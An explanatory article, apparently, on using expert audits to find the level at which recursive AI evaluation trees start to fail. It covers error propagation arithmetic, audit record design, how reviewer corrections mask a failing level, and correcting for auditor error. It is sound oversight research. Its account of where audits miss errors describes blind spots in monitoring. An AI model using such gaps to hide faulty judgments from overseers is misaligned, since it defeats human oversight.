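# Finding the level at which recursive evaluation starts to fail, using expert audits

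## Recursive evaluation and what an expert audit of one level measures

Recursive evaluation is a way of judging a large or difficult piece of work using AI judgments of its parts, each made in the same way one level down. It matters to people who train and oversee AI systems because those systems now produce work that no single reviewer can check in full in reasonable time, such as a large code base or a study with all its logs and data. The reviewer instead relies on a handful of verdicts about the parts. If the verdicts become unreliable at some level, a reviewer higher up is unlikely to notice, because they see only the verdicts. In an expert audit, a qualified person checks for this by judging a sample of items from each level afresh and measuring how often the new verdicts differ from the original ones.

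### Recursive reward modeling

The best-known version of the idea is in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). In ordinary reward modeling, people rate what an AI agent does, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the agent trains to score well with the reward model. This stops working when people can no longer rate the agent's work. Leike and colleagues proposed starting with an agent $A_1$ on a task that people can rate unaided, then having $A_1$ help the user evaluate a more capable agent $A_2$. In general, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate $A_k$. For example, $A_{k-1}$ might summarize the plot and check the grammar of a novel that $A_k$ wrote, or review whether the experiments in a research paper by $A_k$ were sound.

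The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production, so that each helper has a narrower job than the agent it helps to evaluate. It also depends on how errors carry over between levels. Leike and colleagues left open whether the errors of $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger errors in $A_k$, or whether a good design could reduce them from one level to the next. If someone could bound the accumulation, they argued, one could make a case for the whole stack resembling a proof by induction. Nobody has settled this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, still call it unclear whether recursive reward modeling works for research tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Auditing each level gives evidence about one particular system, but doesn't answer the general question.

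The same structure appears in systems that evaluate or monitor without training a model. Anthropic has used a two-level version to watch for abuse of its computer-use feature. A model summarizes single interactions, then summarizes the summaries, and human reviewers start from these second-level summaries. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a model splits a query into a tree of subproblems, delegates them and evaluates whether the work was done. A reliable judge at every point of such a tree is expensive, which is a good reason to audit a sample.

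### A small tree, and how to count its levels

Suppose an AI agent has run a study and written it up, and the write-up concludes that a new training method beats an older one. Someone has to decide whether the evidence supports that conclusion. The decision breaks into seven questions:

- Level 2: Does the evidence support the conclusion?
  - Level 1: Did the agent run the main experiment properly?
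    - Level 0: Does the code compute the metric that the write-up names?
    - Level 0: Do the numbers in the results table match the logs?
  - Level 1: Is the comparison with the older method fair?
    - Level 0: Does the older paper contain the figure that the agent quotes?
    - Level 0: Did both methods run on the same test set?

A judge, human or AI, answers each level-0 question directly from the code, the logs or the older paper. The judge of each level-1 question works from the two level-0 verdicts beneath it, and the judge of the level-2 question works from the two level-1 verdicts.

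Levels here are numbered from the bottom. A level-0 judgment uses no other judgments as input, and a level-$k$ judgment uses judgments from level $k-1$. A judgment's level is its height in the tree, meaning the length of the longest path from it down to a leaf, so a judge who combines a level-0 verdict with a level-1 verdict is working at level 2. Depth is counted from the top. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), for example, puts a complete solution at depth zero and its fragments at greater depths. In the tree above, the check of the results table against the logs has height 0 and depth 2.

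Height is a better count than depth for auditing because trees differ in size. A longer study might need five levels where this one needs three. Level 0 is a direct check in both trees, but depth 2 is a direct check in the small tree and may be a broad judgment in the large one. A disagreement rate pooled across both trees at depth 2 would therefore be hard to interpret.

### Counting disagreements

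An assisted judgment is the verdict that a human or model reaches at some level using the judgments from below. For convenience, the term also covers verdicts at level 0, where there are no judgments from below. An expert audit is an independent verdict on a sampled item by a qualified person who hasn't seen the assisted judgment. In the example, an expert auditing "Did the agent run the main experiment properly?" would answer by examining the code and logs, without knowing the level-1 judge's verdict.

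If experts audit $n$ items at one level and differ from the assisted judgment on $x$ of them, the disagreement rate of that level is

$$d = \frac{x}{n}.$$

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. An AI judge decided whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities, and two doctoral students in security labeled a random sample of 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The students agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48, so $x = 2$, $n = 50$ and $d = 4\%$. In both disagreements, the students saw a match that the judge had rejected.

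Another sample of 50 would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for yes-or-no scores as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{50}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The standard 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$, which here runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. A negative disagreement rate is impossible, so something has gone wrong. The formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples and for rates near zero, and audits tend to have both. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 items and found that the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. An audit with no disagreements at all fares worse still, since the formula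 then gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which never leaves the range from 0 to 100%. With $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{d + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.0784 \pm 0.0665}{1.0768},$$

which comes to 1.1% and 13.5%. So an audit with 96% agreement is compatible with a judge who differs from the experts on more than one finding in eight. More audits narrow the range, but slowly: it takes four times as many to halve the standard error.

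Both formulas also assume that the audited items are independent draws. Four level-0 items from the same tree aren't independent, because they concern the same study by the same agent, and whatever made one hard may have made the others hard too. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping made the standard error about three times as large on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. A simple precaution is to audit at most one item per level from each tree.

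### Why the trouble can start at one level

Each level of the tree has its own kind of question and input, and often its own model or staff, so quality need not decline evenly from bottom to top. If it did, there would be no particular level to look for. A level can fail in at least three ways while the level below stays sound.

One reason a judge can fail above level 0 is that its inputs change. A model's predictions are reliable only on inputs like those it trained on, and above level 0 the inputs are text that other judges produced. Suppose a lab swaps in a new level-0 model whose verdicts are just as accurate but much longer and more hedged. The level-1 judge now reads text unlike anything in its training, and its error rate may rise even though level 0 is no less accurate. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe this shift as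 more severe higher in the summarization tree, though they did not measure it systematically.

The questions also become more abstract. Anyone can look up whether the numbers match the logs, but deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion takes judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some subtasks of hard research questions to stay difficult enough that experts disagree about them. They also argue that existing oversight schemes have no satisfactory way to recombine answers that share a weakness. In the small tree, for example, both level-1 verdicts depend on the test set. If examples from it had leaked into the new method's training data, the experiment and the comparison would both be compromised, and a level-2 judge who counted the two verdicts as separate support would be overconfident. The four level-0 verdicts could still all be correct, because none of the four questions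 is about a leak.

The human also relies on the output of lower levels, and Leike and colleagues expected this reliance to grow with $k$, as the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of the detail to automated systems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how such reliance affects accuracy. Raters checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and the analysis focused on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Raters who saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored about 85% where it was right, against 71% for unaided raters. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, who scored 61.5%. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters on the sentences the fact-checker got right and no worse on the others. In a later round,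 with more practiced raters, the full display including the AI's confidence reduced overall accuracy below the unaided level.

Those experiments involved a single step of assistance, so applying them to a stack is an extrapolation, though it seems a fairly safe one. It suggests that a level can start to fail just because someone changed what its judges see, for example by replacing log excerpts with a bare "pass".

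### Where quality drops, and whether it has dropped lately

Audits by level can show at which level quality drops, by comparing levels, and whether a given level has got worse since last month, by comparing its results over time. These two comparisons are easy to confuse. The figures below are invented for a hypothetical lab that audits 200 items per level each month.

| Level | Disagreements in October | Disagreements in November |
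|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 200 (4%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| 1 | 12 of 200 (6%) | 26 of 200 (13%) |
| 2 | 30 of 200 (15%) | 38 of 200 (19%) |

In October, the big step is between level 1 and level 2. By November, the rate at level 1 had more than doubled, from 6% (standard error 1.7 points) to 13% (2.4 points). The rise at level 2, from 15% (2.5 points) to 19% (2.8 points), could easily be chance. A team that tracked only changes over time would find the problem at level 1 but miss that level 2 was already weak in October. If it instead compared levels only in November, it would see the first big step at level 1 without knowing that the step had appeared in the past month.

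Comparisons across levels can mislead because the questions differ, and some extra disagreement is expected at level 2 simply because its questions are harder. Comparisons over time use roughly the same kind of questions, but they can mislead because the AI agents, the judges and the experts may all change. *Who Drifted* (2026) is about telling a changed system from a changed judge.

Few published results are broken down by level, and noise in them can easily be mistaken for a bad level. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had people answer exam questions with the help of AI critiques, then critiques of those critiques, and so on up to a third order. Each order evaluates earlier judgments rather than parts, but the levels build on one another in a similar way. Accuracy fell from the second order to the third in three of four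 settings, by 1.6, 3.1 and 4.7 points, and rose by 7.8 points in the fourth. With 64 questions per setting, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so none of these changes can be distinguished from chance.

### Four things that raise a disagreement rate

Suppose the rise at level 1 in the invented table is real. It still doesn't follow that the level-1 judge has got worse. A disagreement involves two verdicts on one item, and the rate can go up for any of these reasons:

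- Judgment at the level got worse. The level-1 judge receives correct verdicts on the code and the logs and still draws the wrong conclusion about the experiment.
- The inputs from below got worse. The level-1 judge reasons as well as it did in October, but the log check now passes tables that don't match, and good reasoning from a false verdict leads to a false answer.
- The auditors became less reliable. The lab may have brought in new experts, or given the old ones less time. Expert verdicts on hard questions are shaky to begin with: in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing the same pair of AI-generated research reports agreed only 58% of the time.
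- The items got harder. In November the agents may have taken on messier experiments, on which judges and experts alike make more mistakes.

The causes need different remedies. Retraining the level-1 judge is wasted effort if the log check is at fault, and it may do harm if the auditors are wrong, since the judge would then learn from their mistakes. The causes can also offset one another, so the rate can stay flat in a month of easy items even though the judge has got worse.

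## What to record so that a level's own errors can be told from inherited ones

Simple arithmetic shows how easy it is to confuse a level's own mistakes with those it inherits from below.

### How errors build up when no level is bad

Let $e_k$ be the share of judgments at level $k$ that are wrong. A judge who receives right judgments from below can still reach a wrong verdict, and the own error rate $a_k$ is how often that happens. A judge who receives wrong judgments will usually go wrong too, and the carry-over rate $c_k$ is how often that happens. Weighting each rate by how often its case comes up gives

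$$e_k = (1 - e_{k-1})\,a_k + e_{k-1}\,c_k.$$

Take an invented stack in which level 0 is wrong 5% of the time, and every higher level has an own error rate of 4% and a carry-over rate of 90%. At level 1,

$$e_1 = 0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.038 + 0.045 = 0.083,$$

or 8.3%. Putting 8.3% back into the formula gives 11.1% at level 2, and the same step gives 13.6% at level 3 and 15.7% at level 4. So the error rate at level 4 is nearly twice the rate at level 1, although no level is worse than another. Anyone who took the highest error rate as the sign of a bad level would blame level 4 for nothing.

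With these rates the formula simplifies to $e_k = 0.04 + 0.86\,e_{k-1}$, so each rise in the error rate is 0.86 times the one before, and the rate approaches a ceiling of $0.04/0.14 \approx 28.6\%$ however tall the tree is. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a related formula for a model's chain of reasoning, in which earlier errors add to the failure rate of every later step. In that formula the failure rate grows by a constant factor per step, so it only makes sense while the result stays below 100%. The paper presents it as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit it to data.

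The ceiling depends heavily on the carry-over rate. If that rate were 45% instead of 90%, level 4 would be wrong only 6.7% of the time. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from level to level or a good design can shrink them. In this simple model, the answer depends largely on how often judges notice a wrong input.

The formula treats a judge's input as a single item that is either right or wrong, but each judge in the small tree receives two verdicts. If each verdict is wrong 5% of the time, independently, then at least one is wrong in $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of cases. Using 9.75% instead of 5% raises the calculated error rate at level 1 from 8.3% to 12.4%, assuming that one wrong verdict raises the judge's error rate as much as two.

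The table compares the sound stack with two faulty ones. All three are invented. In one faulty stack, level 3's own error rate rises from 4% to 12%. In the other, level 3 is fine but level 0 is wrong 15% of the time.

| Level | No bad level | Own error rate of 12% at level 3 | Error rate of 15% at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 18.5% |
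| 3 | 13.6% | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 21.8% | 21.1% |

When level 3 breaks, its error rate rises to $0.889 \times 0.12 + 0.111 \times 0.90 \approx 20.7\%$. Level 4's error rate also rises, by about 6 points, and remains the highest in the stack, although its judges work as well as before. The fault at level 0 produces almost the same figures at levels 3 and 4. Auditing level 0 too would show which fault occurred here, but it is more direct to check, for each item, whether the level-3 judge had good inputs.

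Both effects can also occur together. In an early experiment, EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic expressions one operation at a time. Accuracy fell from 66% at one level of nesting to 39% at two and 17% at three. Some of the drop came from inherited errors, because one mistaken step often carried through to the final answer. But EleutherAI also measured the share of individual steps that were wrong, which rose from 34% to 59% and then 80%. The steps themselves had become too hard for the model, which EleutherAI could not have learned from final accuracy alone.

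### Two verdicts for every audited item

To separate a level's own errors from inherited ones, the expert has to answer the judge's question twice. One answer is what the judge's inputs support, taken at face value. The other is the true answer, which the expert finds by checking the code, the logs and the older paper. The expert gives both answers without seeing the assisted judgment, which is compared with them afterwards.

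Suppose a level-1 judge is asked "Did the agent run the main experiment properly?" and receives two level-0 verdicts, that the code computes the right metric and that the results table matches the logs. The judge answers yes, and so does an expert who takes the verdicts at face value. The expert then opens the logs, finds that several rows of the table don't match, and gives "no" as the true answer. The judge drew a reasonable conclusion from a false input, so the mistake comes from level 0. At level 0, the expert's two answers are normally the same, because the judge works from the same material as the expert.

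For a yes-or-no question, comparing the assisted judgment with the two expert answers has four possible results. Here is how often each might occur in 200 level-3 audits of each of the two faulty stacks. The counts are invented to match the rates above, assuming the experts are always right.

| Inputs supported | Assisted judgment | Fault at level 3 | Fault at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Right | 157 | 156 |
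| The true answer | Wrong (own error) | 21 | 7 |
| A false answer | Wrong (inherited error) | 20 | 33 |
| A false answer | Right (rescue) | 2 | 4 |

A plain comparison with the true answer would give 41 disagreements in one stack and 40 in the other, which is too close to tell the two faults apart. The own error rates differ much more, at $21/178 = 11.8\%$ with the fault at level 3 and $7/163 = 4.3\%$ with the fault at level 0. The carry-over rates, $20/22$ and $33/37$, are both close to 90%, but they rest on few items because most inputs are sound. The Wilson interval for $20/22$ runs from 72% to 97%.

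A rescue may mean that the judge noticed something odd about the inputs, or just that the judge's own mistake happened to cancel the inherited one. If a question has more than two possible answers, the verdict can also match neither the truth nor the answer the inputs support. The judge has then added a new error to an inherited one, and the record should include both.

Sorting items by what the inputs support is slightly different from sorting them by whether every input was true, because an input can contain a mistake that doesn't affect the question. If the judge then gets the question wrong, the error is the judge's own. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data analyses, has a similar rule. Graders may call an error a "cascade error" only if the current step has no obvious new mistake, the step used a wrong earlier result, and correcting that result would probably fix the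 answer.

Inputs can also be true and still support a false answer because they omit something, such as a leak of test examples in the small tree. The fault then lies in how the question was divided. To distinguish this from a false input, the expert should also mark which inputs, if any, were false.

Some graders combine the two questions in a single label. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, gives the example of a step that reports a dog bark that isn't there. A later step that relies on the bark to choose an answer counts as incorrect and takes the error type of the original false observation. A later step that only restates the earlier reasoning counts as correct. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs one label per step, but for error rates by level it is better to store both answers and combine them later, because they can't be recovered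 from the single label.

### What an audit misses if it only checks against the inputs

The true answer usually takes the most work to get, so it is tempting to leave it out of the record. Wu and colleagues left it out in 2021, when they trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels. The models summarized short passages (height 0), then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book, usually at height 3. Labelers rated each summary against the text the model had worked from. Above height 0, that text was a set of other summaries, and the labelers did not check the new summary against the corresponding part of the book.

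To evaluate the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues picked 40 popular books published in 2020 and had two labelers read each one in full. Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any of the individual tasks. The team was not surprised, since the errors made at each level all end up in the final summary, while a rating of one task covers only the errors made in that task.

Their example from *Pride and Prejudice* shows how. In one passage, somebody asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler who saw the same passage would have had little reason to object, and a higher summary that repeated the proposal would have been faithful to its input.

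The same happens in the invented stack with no bad level, where a check against the inputs would find errors in under 5% of judgments at every level above 0, although 15.7% of the judgments at level 4 are wrong. So a large gap between local scores and the final score may come from ordinary accumulation of errors, and doesn't prove that any level is bad.

Checking only against the inputs is still a decent way to look for a bad level. In the 200 invented audits, it would find 23 errors with the fault at level 3 and 11 with the fault at level 0, a difference in the right direction. But it doesn't show how often the verdicts are wrong, and it can't detect that a question was never asked. It also counts every rescue as an error, so a team that trained its judges on the results would teach them to ignore their doubts about the inputs.

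Poor inputs can make even the local check less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed with one another less when they considered the input summaries less coherent. They later thought that letting labelers consult the original text might have reduced the accumulation of errors. They hadn't done so because their models could read only a limited amount of text at once, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labelers' job harder.

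Time would also have been a problem. Reading a whole book took a labeler more than 12 hours, and reading and summarizing one took over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. When the true answer takes that long to get, a team could collect the local answer for many items and the true answer for a random subset. The subset has to be random because experts who investigate only suspicious items will overestimate the error rate.

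### How accuracy depends on the inputs

Wen and colleagues published figures that come close to measured rates of own error and carry-over. In their design, a first-order critic is given a question and two responses to it, and answers the question itself. A second-order critic is also given two first-order critiques, and a third-order critic is given all of that plus two second-order critiques. Because the critics at every stage answer the original question, the team could score every stage against an answer key.

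In the AI-only version, one model filled every role on standard test sets in subjects such as mathematics and science. The team repeated the process ten times per question, then sorted the results by whether the two inputs from the stage below were right. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Model and stage | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both inputs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
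| Qwen2.5 14B, first order | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second order | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, third order | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2 9B, first order | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma2 9B, second order | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma2 9B, third order | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |

At second order, Qwen2.5 14B's own error rate was 2.9%. Its carry-over rate was 44.3% when one input was wrong and 98.4% when both were. A single carry-over rate is therefore a rough summary when judges receive several inputs, and the record should list each input separately.

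A low own error rate can also make a judge look better than it is. In this design, a judge that copied any answer on which its two inputs agreed would have an own error rate of zero, but a carry-over rate of 100% when both inputs were wrong. Qwen2.5 14B came close to this. Gemma2 9B departed from its inputs more often at first order, which corrected 13.6% of the cases with two wrong inputs but introduced errors in 35.7% of the cases with two right ones. Either rate alone would give the wrong idea of both models.

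These percentages come from small 2024 models tested on questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about current judges. Results from newer models would also be difficult to interpret, because questions on which both inputs are wrong tend to be hard, and the model might have failed on them anyway.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested this by giving Qwen3-4B, a newer but still small model, four candidate solutions to problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions. As a control, the same model solved the same problems without candidates.

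| Candidates | Accuracy with candidates | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| All four wrong | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| Exactly one right | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more right | 88.7% | 59.7% |

The model was wrong 72.3% of the time with no candidates and 84.5% of the time with four wrong candidates, so the wrong candidates account for only about 12 points of the error rate. Even those 12 points may not all be inherited error, because accuracy also fell by about 16 points when Farmanfarmaian swapped in solutions to unrelated problems. Most of the model's wrong answers repeated one of the wrong candidates, but so did 37% to 51% of the wrong answers in the control, where the model had never seen those candidates.

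This experiment ran one model once over 60 problems, and only about 20 of them decided the comparison for all-wrong candidates. The gain with exactly one right candidate was not statistically clear. The model was also solving problems rather than judging work. Still, the caution applies to audits. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), which covers errors that spread through AI systems that look up documents in several steps, estimates propagation by counting how often an error at one stage comes with an error at the next, but acknowledges that this can't distinguish propagation from coincidence. A carry-over rate from audits has the same weakness and can be too high, since a hard item can cause judges at two levels to err separately. The own error rate is biased low instead, because items with sound inputs are likely to be easier than average.

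### The audit record

An audit record needs enough detail to calculate both rates and to check later whether difficulty or a change of staff explains them. The middle column shows an invented record for the level-1 question about the main experiment.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | Calculating rates by height in the tree |
| Inputs as received | "Metric correct: yes" and "Table matches logs: yes", with all accompanying text | Establishing what the judge could have known |
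| Assisted verdict before any correction | Yes | Measuring the judge without the help of later reviewers |
| Expert's answer from the inputs | Yes | Finding the level's own errors |
| Expert's true answer | No; the log check was wrong | Finding inherited errors and their source |
| Auditor | Expert 7 | Comparing experts with one another |
| Dates | Judged November 3, audited November 10 | Matching changes in the rates with events |
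| Difficulty | 2 out of 5; 40 minutes | Comparing like with like |
| Model version | Model, prompt and display settings | Linking errors to a particular setup |

The expert should work from a saved copy of the inputs, because somebody may revise a lower verdict after the judge has used it. The expert should decide what answer the inputs support before looking for the true answer, since it's hard to take a verdict at face value after learning that it is false. But the inputs may then influence the expert's view of the truth, even if the expert never sees the assisted judgment. Having a different expert answer each question avoids this, but costs more.

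Naming the false input, as the example does, is useful because a label for the visible failure leaves out most of what a repair needs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In 37 of the 88 runs for which people had already marked a decisive mistake, the fault entered before that step. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs, which had five different kinds of origin. Sixteen of the 44 began with a made-up fact or result, and six with a garbled handoff between agents. A better check of sources might help with the made-up facts but wouldn't help a verifier working on the wrong task.

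An AI model did the tracing, without a human check on its consistency, and the runs were of agents doing tasks rather than judges evaluating them. Two lessons still apply to audits. Wang and colleagues first tried their record on 20 runs and found 14 points on which its categories did not fit, so a pilot is well worth doing. They also found that in 25 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter had stopped the system and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An audit record should therefore show whether a verdict came from the judge or was a default after a crash, so that software faults are not counted as bad judgment.

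Difficulty is the vaguest field, and the expert should fill it in before learning whether the judge was right. The type of item can be as informative as a difficulty rating. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes an AI pipeline that sorts the opinions in scientific peer reviews, and doctoral students checked its steps on 50 papers. One step decides which opinions are wrong when a reviewer and a paper's authors disagree. Its accuracy was 66.8% overall, but 79.8% for accepted papers and 50.0% for rejected ones. A month with more rejected papers would therefore lower the step's measured accuracy even if the step itself had not changed.

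### Why the verdict has to be the uncorrected one

Many teams will have someone review a level's verdicts and fix mistakes before passing them up. That is good for the final result, but a log that keeps only the corrected verdicts can hide a failing level.

Suppose that reviewers catch 70% of the wrong verdicts at level 3 in the invented stack. While the level is sound, its true error rate of 13.6% appears in the log as $0.136 \times 0.30 = 4.1\%$. When the level breaks, its own error rate triples and the true rate rises to 20.7%, but the logged rate rises only to 6.2%. If the reviewers also become more careful that month and catch 80%, the logged rate is $0.207 \times 0.20 = 4.1\%$, the same as before the level broke.

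Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and measures it with a masking index, the success rate after correction divided by the success rate before. In one example, an AI agent is right 66.7% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The corrected success rate is $0.667 + 0.333 \times 0.70 = 0.90$, so the masking index is $0.90/0.667 = 1.35$. In simulated chains where each stage worked from the previous stage's corrected output, the index rose from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the fifth.

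The evidence is one independent author's model and simulations that share its assumptions, such as that a reviewer's catch rate never changes. So the size of the effect in a real system is unknown. But the basic arithmetic is hard to dispute, and so is Azevedo's advice to log results before and after correction wherever one part of a system hands work to another.

In a tree of judgments, each verdict should be saved when the judge submits it, and any correction should be stored separately. The record of the judgment one level up should list the corrected verdict under "inputs as received", because that is what the next judge saw.

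## Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from the experts

In the invented audits above, the experts were always right. Real experts make mistakes, which can raise or lower the disagreement rate. An expert's mistake adds a disagreement if the assisted judgment was right, but if the assisted judgment was also wrong on a yes-or-no question, the two agree and the error isn't counted.

### Double audits

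Let $e$ be the share of assisted judgments at a level that are wrong, and $a$ the auditor error rate, which is the share of expert verdicts that are wrong. (This $a$ has no subscript and is unrelated to $a_k$, a level's own error rate.) Suppose that every question is yes-or-no and that the two kinds of error are independent. The expert and the assisted judgment disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

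$$d = e(1-a) + a(1-e) = e + a - 2ea.$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. A double audit, in which two experts judge the same item without seeing each other's verdicts, supplies a second equation. If the experts also err independently of each other, they disagree at the rate

$$q = 2a(1-a).$$

Solving for $a$, and then for $e$, gives

$$a = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2q}}{2}, \qquad e = \frac{d-a}{1-2a}.$$

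The equation for $a$ has another solution above 50%, so this step assumes that experts are right more than half the time. Their error rates can differ. If the lab pairs them at random, $a$ is the average error rate of the pool.

Suppose a lab audits 200 items once and another 200 items twice at each of two levels. The counts are invented.

| | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and assisted judgment disagree ($d$) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
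| Two experts disagree ($q$) | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 51 of 200 (25.5%) |
| Auditor error rate ($a$) | 5% | 15% |
| Corrected error rate ($e$) | 7.8% | 7.1% |

At level 1, $\sqrt{1-0.19} = 0.9$, so $a = 5\%$ and $e = 0.07/0.90 = 7.8\%$. At level 3, $\sqrt{1-0.51} = 0.7$, so $a = 15\%$ and $e = 0.05/0.70 = 7.1\%$. The correction removes the whole 8-point rise in the raw disagreement rate, which most people would call a real increase given its standard error of 3.6 points. The level-3 questions are harder for the experts, but the assisted judgments are about as good as at level 1.

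Under these assumptions, $d$ is smaller than $q$ exactly when $e$ is smaller than $a$, so a reader can compare $e$ with $a$ from such a table without solving for either. At level 3, the assisted judgment differs from an expert less often than a second expert does, so it makes fewer mistakes than the experts auditing it.

The same correction works for the expert's other answer, which takes the inputs at face value. If the lab double-audits that question too, the correction gives the level's own error rate.

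### What the correction costs

Dividing by $1-2a$ also magnifies the sampling error. With $a = 15\%$ the variance grows by a factor of $1/0.7^2 \approx 2.04$, so the standard error at level 3 goes from 2.8 points to 4.0. That still treats $a$ as known. The 200 double audits leave $a$ with a standard error of 2.2 points, which adds about 2.7 points of uncertainty to $e$, and the two sources combine to

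$$\sqrt{4.0^2 + 2.7^2} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}.$$

At level 1 the same calculation gives 2.8 points. The corrected difference between the levels is therefore −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.6, and its 95% interval runs from about −12 to +10. So the double audits remove the evidence that level 3 is worse, but they don't show that it is as good as level 1. (If the single and double audits share items, their errors move together, and it is safer to get the interval by resampling whole items.)

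Measuring $a$ once and using it at every level saves money but can distort the comparison between levels. In the example, applying the average of the two auditor error rates, 10%, to both levels gives corrected error rates of 2.5% and 12.5%, a fivefold increase that doesn't exist. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem when AI judges grade models and human labels are used to correct the judges. The relevant quantity there is Youden's $J$, the judge's accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus one, which corresponds to $1-2a$ here. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Levels of a tree differ at least as much as two models answering the same questions,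 so each level needs its own double audits.

### Misses and false alarms

A single auditor error rate also hides which way the experts go wrong. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the share of right assisted judgments that an expert contradicts, and $s$ the catch rate, the share of wrong ones that an expert contradicts. Then $d = es + (1-e)f$, and so

$$e = \frac{d-f}{s-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen (1978) worked out this correction for medicine in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. The share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, because some healthy people test positive and some ill people test negative. In an audit, the expert corresponds to the test and a wrong judgment to the disease. Setting $f = a$ and $s = 1-a$ gives the earlier formula.

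The difference can be very large. In each of the three invented groups of experts below, the two error rates average 15% and the disagreement rate is 20%.

| False alarms ($f$) | Misses ($1-s$) | Corrected error rate ($e$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 21.4% |
| 15% | 15% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 0% |

False alarms matter more because most assisted judgments are right, so there are many more chances to raise one. A lab can't tell which row it is in from double audits alone. It also needs a calibration set, a batch of assisted judgments that it already knows to be right or wrong.

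Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to AI judges and give a variance formula that counts the uncertainty in the calibration set as well as in the main sample. In the notation used here it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \frac{\dfrac{d(1-d)}{n} + (1-e)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + e^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of known-right and known-wrong judgments. For the level-3 example, with $f = 15\%$ and $s = 85\%$, splitting 100 calibration items evenly gives a standard error of 7.8 points. Using 90 right judgments and 10 wrong ones brings it down to 6.5, again because false alarms dominate. Lee and colleagues choose the split by starting with a pilot of about 10 items of each kind.

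*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. It proves that a test that has to estimate those two rates is always less sensitive than one that knows them, and calls the difference the oracle gap. Setting sensible limits on the two rates in advance narrows the gap.

Both papers treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some protocol has already resolved their disagreements, and Feng and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference over testing raw AI scores. This method also corrects a large set of AI scores toward a small set of human ones. If a lab uses single expert verdicts as the labels in any of these methods, the corrected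 figure will include the experts' mistakes.

### When both make the same mistake

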